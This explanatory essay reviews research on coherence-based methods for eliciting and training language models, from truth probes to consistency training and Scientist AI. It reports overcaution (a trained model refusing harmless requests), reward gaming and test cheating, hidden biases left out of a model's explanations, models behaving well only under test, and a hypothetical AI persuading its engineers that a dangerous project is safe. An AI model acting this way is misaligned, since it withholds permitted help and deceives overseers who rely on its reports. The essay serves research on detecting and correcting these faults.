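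The researchers turned each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They recorded the model's activations for each text and subtracted the average for all texts with the same ending, to reduce the effect of the words "yes" and "no". They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that turned the activations into a probability that the text was true.

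They adjusted the probe to minimise a penalty with two parts. The first is the squared difference between the probability of "yes" and one minus the probability of "no". The second is the square of the smaller of the two probabilities, which discourages the probe from assigning 50% to every answer. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a penalty of 0.01, while 50% and 50% give 0.25.

Across five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. The penalty didn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers was the true one, so the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

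Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the penalty doesn't single out truth. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. The probe would give "yes" 100% and "no" 0% for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others. These probabilities always add up to 100% and are always confident, so the penalty is zero.

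The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the method will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews that were either positive or negative, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs they perfectly identified which word was there. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes detected her opinion instead of the review's. Simpler statistical methods that did not use the logic of negation gave similar results, which suggests that contrast-consistent search was mostly finding the most prominent features in the activations.

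Adding more logical conditions would probably exclude bananas, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem. A model can better predict what people write if it represents what different people believe. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be as consistent as a historian's, so a search for consistency could find either set of beliefs.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues had much more success in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) with internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a base model. In one task, the method labelled 2,560 proposed solutions to maths problems as "true" or "false".

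The algorithm scores each set of labels. It hides one label at a time, shows the model the others, and records the probability the model gives the hidden one. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplies the total by a weight, and subtracts the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true". If four labels each have a probability of 90% given the others, their logarithms add up to −0.42. If each has a probability of 60%, the total is −2.04. With a weight of 50, the scores before subtracting contradictions are −21 and −102, so the first set scores much higher.

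Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label that the model considers most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it compares the consistent ways to relabel the conflicting pair and uses the one with the highest score.
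4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often when the fall is large or the search is nearly over.

The algorithm then repeats steps 2 to 4. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a set of labels that no single change can improve. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The penalty for contradictions matters because a model can easily predict a label if every example has the same one. On one task, the algorithm almost always ended up giving every example the same label without the penalty.

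Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or an answer key:

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search | People or answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
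| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | Not reported | 80.5% |

People got only 60% right on the last task, so the method can find abilities that human labels would have missed. The researchers also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

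The method failed when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Its labels were no better than guesses, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't depend on whether the poem mentioned the sun. The method can only find concepts that the model already has, so it can't find out what someone wants if the model has no concept that matches it.

### Where the accuracy comes from

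*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can become more accurate without any new information. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model assigns to the whole set. In one example, the questions are which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on chips. Suppose 30% of people use mayonnaise on both. The other 70% never use it. Half of them choose mustard for burgers and, independently, half choose ketchup for chips.

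Mustard and ketchup, at 35% each, are both more popular than mayonnaise, but only 17.5% of people use that pair. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent guess and the most likely to be completely right. But guessing mustard and ketchup gets an average of 0.7 answers right, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise. Even with perfect probabilities, the most coherent set of answers isn't always the one with the fewest mistakes on average.

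The accuracy comes from what the model learned in its original training. Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produced the data. They note that this is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't show that coherence works better than other methods in practice.

They also had a small Llama model answer the same 100 maths problems repeatedly, with some of its earlier answers in view. In the best setting, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. In early trials the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of coherent but poor answers, so they added a correction that kept it closer to its starting point. Even with the correction, accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9%, typically about halfway through, and then fell. Some of that peak is luck, because they picked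 the best round afterwards, but someone without the correct answers would have had trouble knowing when to stop.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote either honest solutions to groups of related maths problems or wrong ones meant to be convincing. A tiny model gave higher probabilities to the wrong solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable, so testing for coherence revealed the deception that separate scoring had missed. However, GPT-5 had instructions to make its wrong solutions convincing, not to make them fit together. If developers rewarded it for both, this test might fail too.

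Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used harder data to test several methods that don't need correct answers. In place of internal coherence maximization, they used a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points, probably because tense is less salient to a model than someone's opinion. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements and similar claims were true, most methods' answers matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth.

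Another experiment mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every method was about equally confident about both. An assessor who used one of these methods on questions of value could get firm, consistent answers that reflect only the most prominent division of the opinions in the model.

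### Training a model to ignore flattery

Developers often want a model that already answers well to keep doing so when someone tries to influence it, which is a more modest aim than finding the truth. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked models plain questions and recorded the replies. They then added irrelevant pressure, such as the user saying she liked a wrong answer, and trained each model to give its original reply anyway. This method is called consistency training, although it mainly improves robustness.

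With this training, Google's Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 86.0% to 89.2%, but the same method worked much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. Gemini also became overcautious. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, it answered 73.1%, down from 98.1%.

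Consistency training teaches a model to behave under pressure as it already does without pressure. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and for the jailbreak training they used only requests that the model refused when they were worded plainly. The training extended the model's good judgment to more situations, but people first had to check that the judgment was good.

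In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had deliberately given bad habits. Some models cheated on tests of their own work, for example, and others confirmed users' wrong answers to maths problems. The training usually reduced cheating, and the best methods did so in 80% of runs. But it usually made models confirm wrong answers more often, and reduced this habit in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

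Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to remove faults that come and go and strengthen stable ones. For methods that generate several replies and keep the highest-scoring one, they prove that a fault becomes more common if higher-scoring replies are more likely to have it. If half of a model's replies flatter the user and those replies always score higher than honest ones, the highest-scoring of three replies will be flattering 87.5% of the time. If honest replies always score higher, it will be flattering 12.5% of the time.

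However, much of the fall in cheating came from training a model on its own replies without selecting among them, and selection was not the main cause of the improvements. Selection did contribute to the rise in flattery. Both methods that Irpan and colleagues had used successfully against flattery were among the seven methods. The results may differ because Africa and Mani had trained their models to confirm what users said, so the models had less good behaviour to copy.

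Consistency training can also hide an influence instead of removing it. In standard consistency training, the model has to reproduce its whole original reply, which never mentioned the user's opinion because the user hadn't given one. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a misleading cue still changed the model's answer after this training. Both models they tested had become much less likely to mention the cue, so a reader of the models' explanations would find fewer signs of the remaining bias.

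The researchers' alternative bases the reward only on how often the model follows the cue. If the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, the reward pushes the 40% towards 5% without targeting the explanation. On kinds of cue not used in training, this reduced the bias at least as much as the standard method, and the models mentioned the cues about as often as before, or more often. One model became less likely to mention the cue used in its training, so the method doesn't completely solve the problem.

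### Rewarding the majority answer

Another approach is to reward a model for agreeing with itself. A developer samples many replies to a problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the replies that gave it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that this at first improved models' mathematics almost as much as training on correct answers. With longer training, the models learned to earn the reward by agreeing on wrong answers, and their accuracy collapsed.

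Rewarding a model for giving its majority answer can remove useful information even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model repeatedly answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, 90% of its replies are right, and on the other 20, 40% are, so 80% of its replies are right overall. If training makes it always give its majority answer, it will be right on the first 80 questions and wrong on the other 20, so its accuracy will still be 80%.

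Before the training, if five replies to a question agree, there is a 97% chance they are right, because the model rarely gives the same answer five times when it is uncertain. After the training, the replies always agree, and the chance they are right is 80%. The model is no less accurate, but its users can no longer use disagreement between replies to tell which answers to doubt.

In statistical terms, this training removes variance and leaves bias. Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. If the right probability is 70% and a model says 50% half the time and 70% the other half, its average answer is 60%. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.01, so the error is 0.02. Training the model to say 60% every time halves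 the error, but further training for agreement won't move its answer to 70%.

Training a model to be coherent across different questions can also remove some kinds of bias. For example, if a model's probabilities tend to be too close to 50%, training it to make its probabilities for related events, such as rain and wind, add up correctly could reduce that bias. This training could not correct a false belief that fits with all the model's other beliefs.

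### Combining coherence with evidence

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues described this system, which they call "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would propose theories to explain what people have observed and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but it would not pursue goals in the world.

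Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that a factory is polluting a river, an 80% chance of dead fish if it is, and a 40% chance of dead fish overall. The chance of both pollution and dead fish is then 24%, so if someone finds dead fish, the chance that the factory is polluting the river should be 24/40, or 60%. If the system gives 90% instead, the objective penalises the mismatch.

The penalty alone can't show that 30% was the right place to start. This approach could be more accurate than rewarding agreement because the probabilities also have to account for the observations, and the system would favour simpler theories. But much of its data would be things people have written, so it would still need to distinguish what is true from what people tend to say, which Farquhar and colleagues' probes failed to do.

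### Is a coherent model more dangerous?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses the split between bias and variance to study how advanced models will fail. It defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. The model that answers 50% or 70% at random has an incoherence of one half. If it always answered 60%, its incoherence would be zero, although it would never be right.

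Most other studies of incoherence look for contradictions between a model's answers to different questions. A model that repeated the same contradictory answers every time would be incoherent by that definition but perfectly coherent by the one in *The Hot Mess of AI*. So *The Hot Mess of AI* could find that models' failures became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted, without contradicting Ajayi and colleagues, who found that reasoning often made models' values more coherent, or Potash, who found no benefit to forecasts from longer reasoning.

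A model's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can also rise because the model has improved. If its squared bias falls from 0.04 to 0.01 while its variance stays at 0.01, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, but its total error falls by more than half. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some experiments but not in others.

If the trend with longer reasoning continues, failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is some comfort to people who worry about AI systems with bad aims, because complicated plans require consistency. If a model has a 90% chance of carrying out each step of a 20-step plan correctly, it has a 12% chance of completing the plan. At 99% per step, that chance rises to 82%. Making a model more consistent therefore makes it better at carrying out harmful plans as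 well as useful ones.

A consistent fault may be easier to find, because it will turn up whenever someone tests for it. But this doesn't help if the model behaves well only during tests. Incoherent models can be dangerous too, since some harmful acts, such as deleting a hospital's records, may take only one step. The results on consistency training suggest that developers should look for stable faults before they train a model to be more consistent, since afterwards the faults may be stronger and harder to see.

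### Fitting with the world, and reasoning well

One way to make coherence a safer target is to require the model to cohere with things outside it too. Some people interested in AI safety have proposed training systems to be wise. They define wisdom as coherence among an agent's values, beliefs, plans and actions, and between these and its evidence, its environment and humanity's values. On this definition, a wise agent believes what its evidence supports and makes plans that serve its values. A brilliant villain could do both, but would not be wise because his values clash with humanity's.

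This definition gives the right result for Caligula only because it already includes the right values. An assessor has to know humanity's values to apply it, so she is checking the agent's values against an outside standard.

Rewarding coherence could also discourage an agent from learning. If new evidence changes its beliefs, its old plans may not fit them, and it needs time to work out new ones. An agent rewarded for coherence at every moment would do better by ignoring the evidence, so developers would have to allow some temporary incoherence.

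Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes in *Legitimate Deliberation* that we should aim for good reasoning instead. Demski starts from the idea of endorsement, where Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a subject if she expects that learning it would lead her to adopt it. Building an AI system to maximise people's endorsement would be a mistake, because the most effective way to do this is probably to exploit their weaknesses. Demski therefore uses "legitimacy" for the ideal that endorsement is meant to track, which is reasoning that actually deserves our trust.

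*Legitimate Deliberation* lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more legitimate. One is avoiding bets that are certain to lose, so coherence still counts. But it also matters whether the assumptions are credible, whether the reasoner started with a conclusion and looked for arguments, whether the argument survives attempts to refute it, and whether an equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. Someone who passed every coherence test by adjusting her beliefs to fit a prejudice would fail several of these other tests.

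Legitimacy also applies to how an AI system learns from people. Demski thinks a system should trust only the future beliefs that it would reach legitimately, which excludes any that depend on manipulating people. Coherence seems to require the system to trust all its future beliefs, because a coherent agent shouldn't be able to predict its own changes of mind. But suppose a system could persuade its engineers that a dangerous project is safe, and they would then train it to believe this too. If it trusted all its future beliefs, it could treat this one as a reason to believe now that the project is safe.

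The proposal is a sketch, and Demski expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. A system that recognised most kinds of manipulation but missed one could still cause a catastrophe. Demski hopes a system that reasons fairly well would work with people to notice and correct its remaining faults, but no one has yet shown that it would.

Goodhart's law also applies to reasoning. If developers reward a model for considering objections, it may learn to write weak objections and refute them. Its chain of thought also may not show how it reached its conclusion. Some items on Demski's list would be harder to fake, such as whether the same way of reasoning has usually been right in other cases. Checking that requires cases where somebody knows the right answer.
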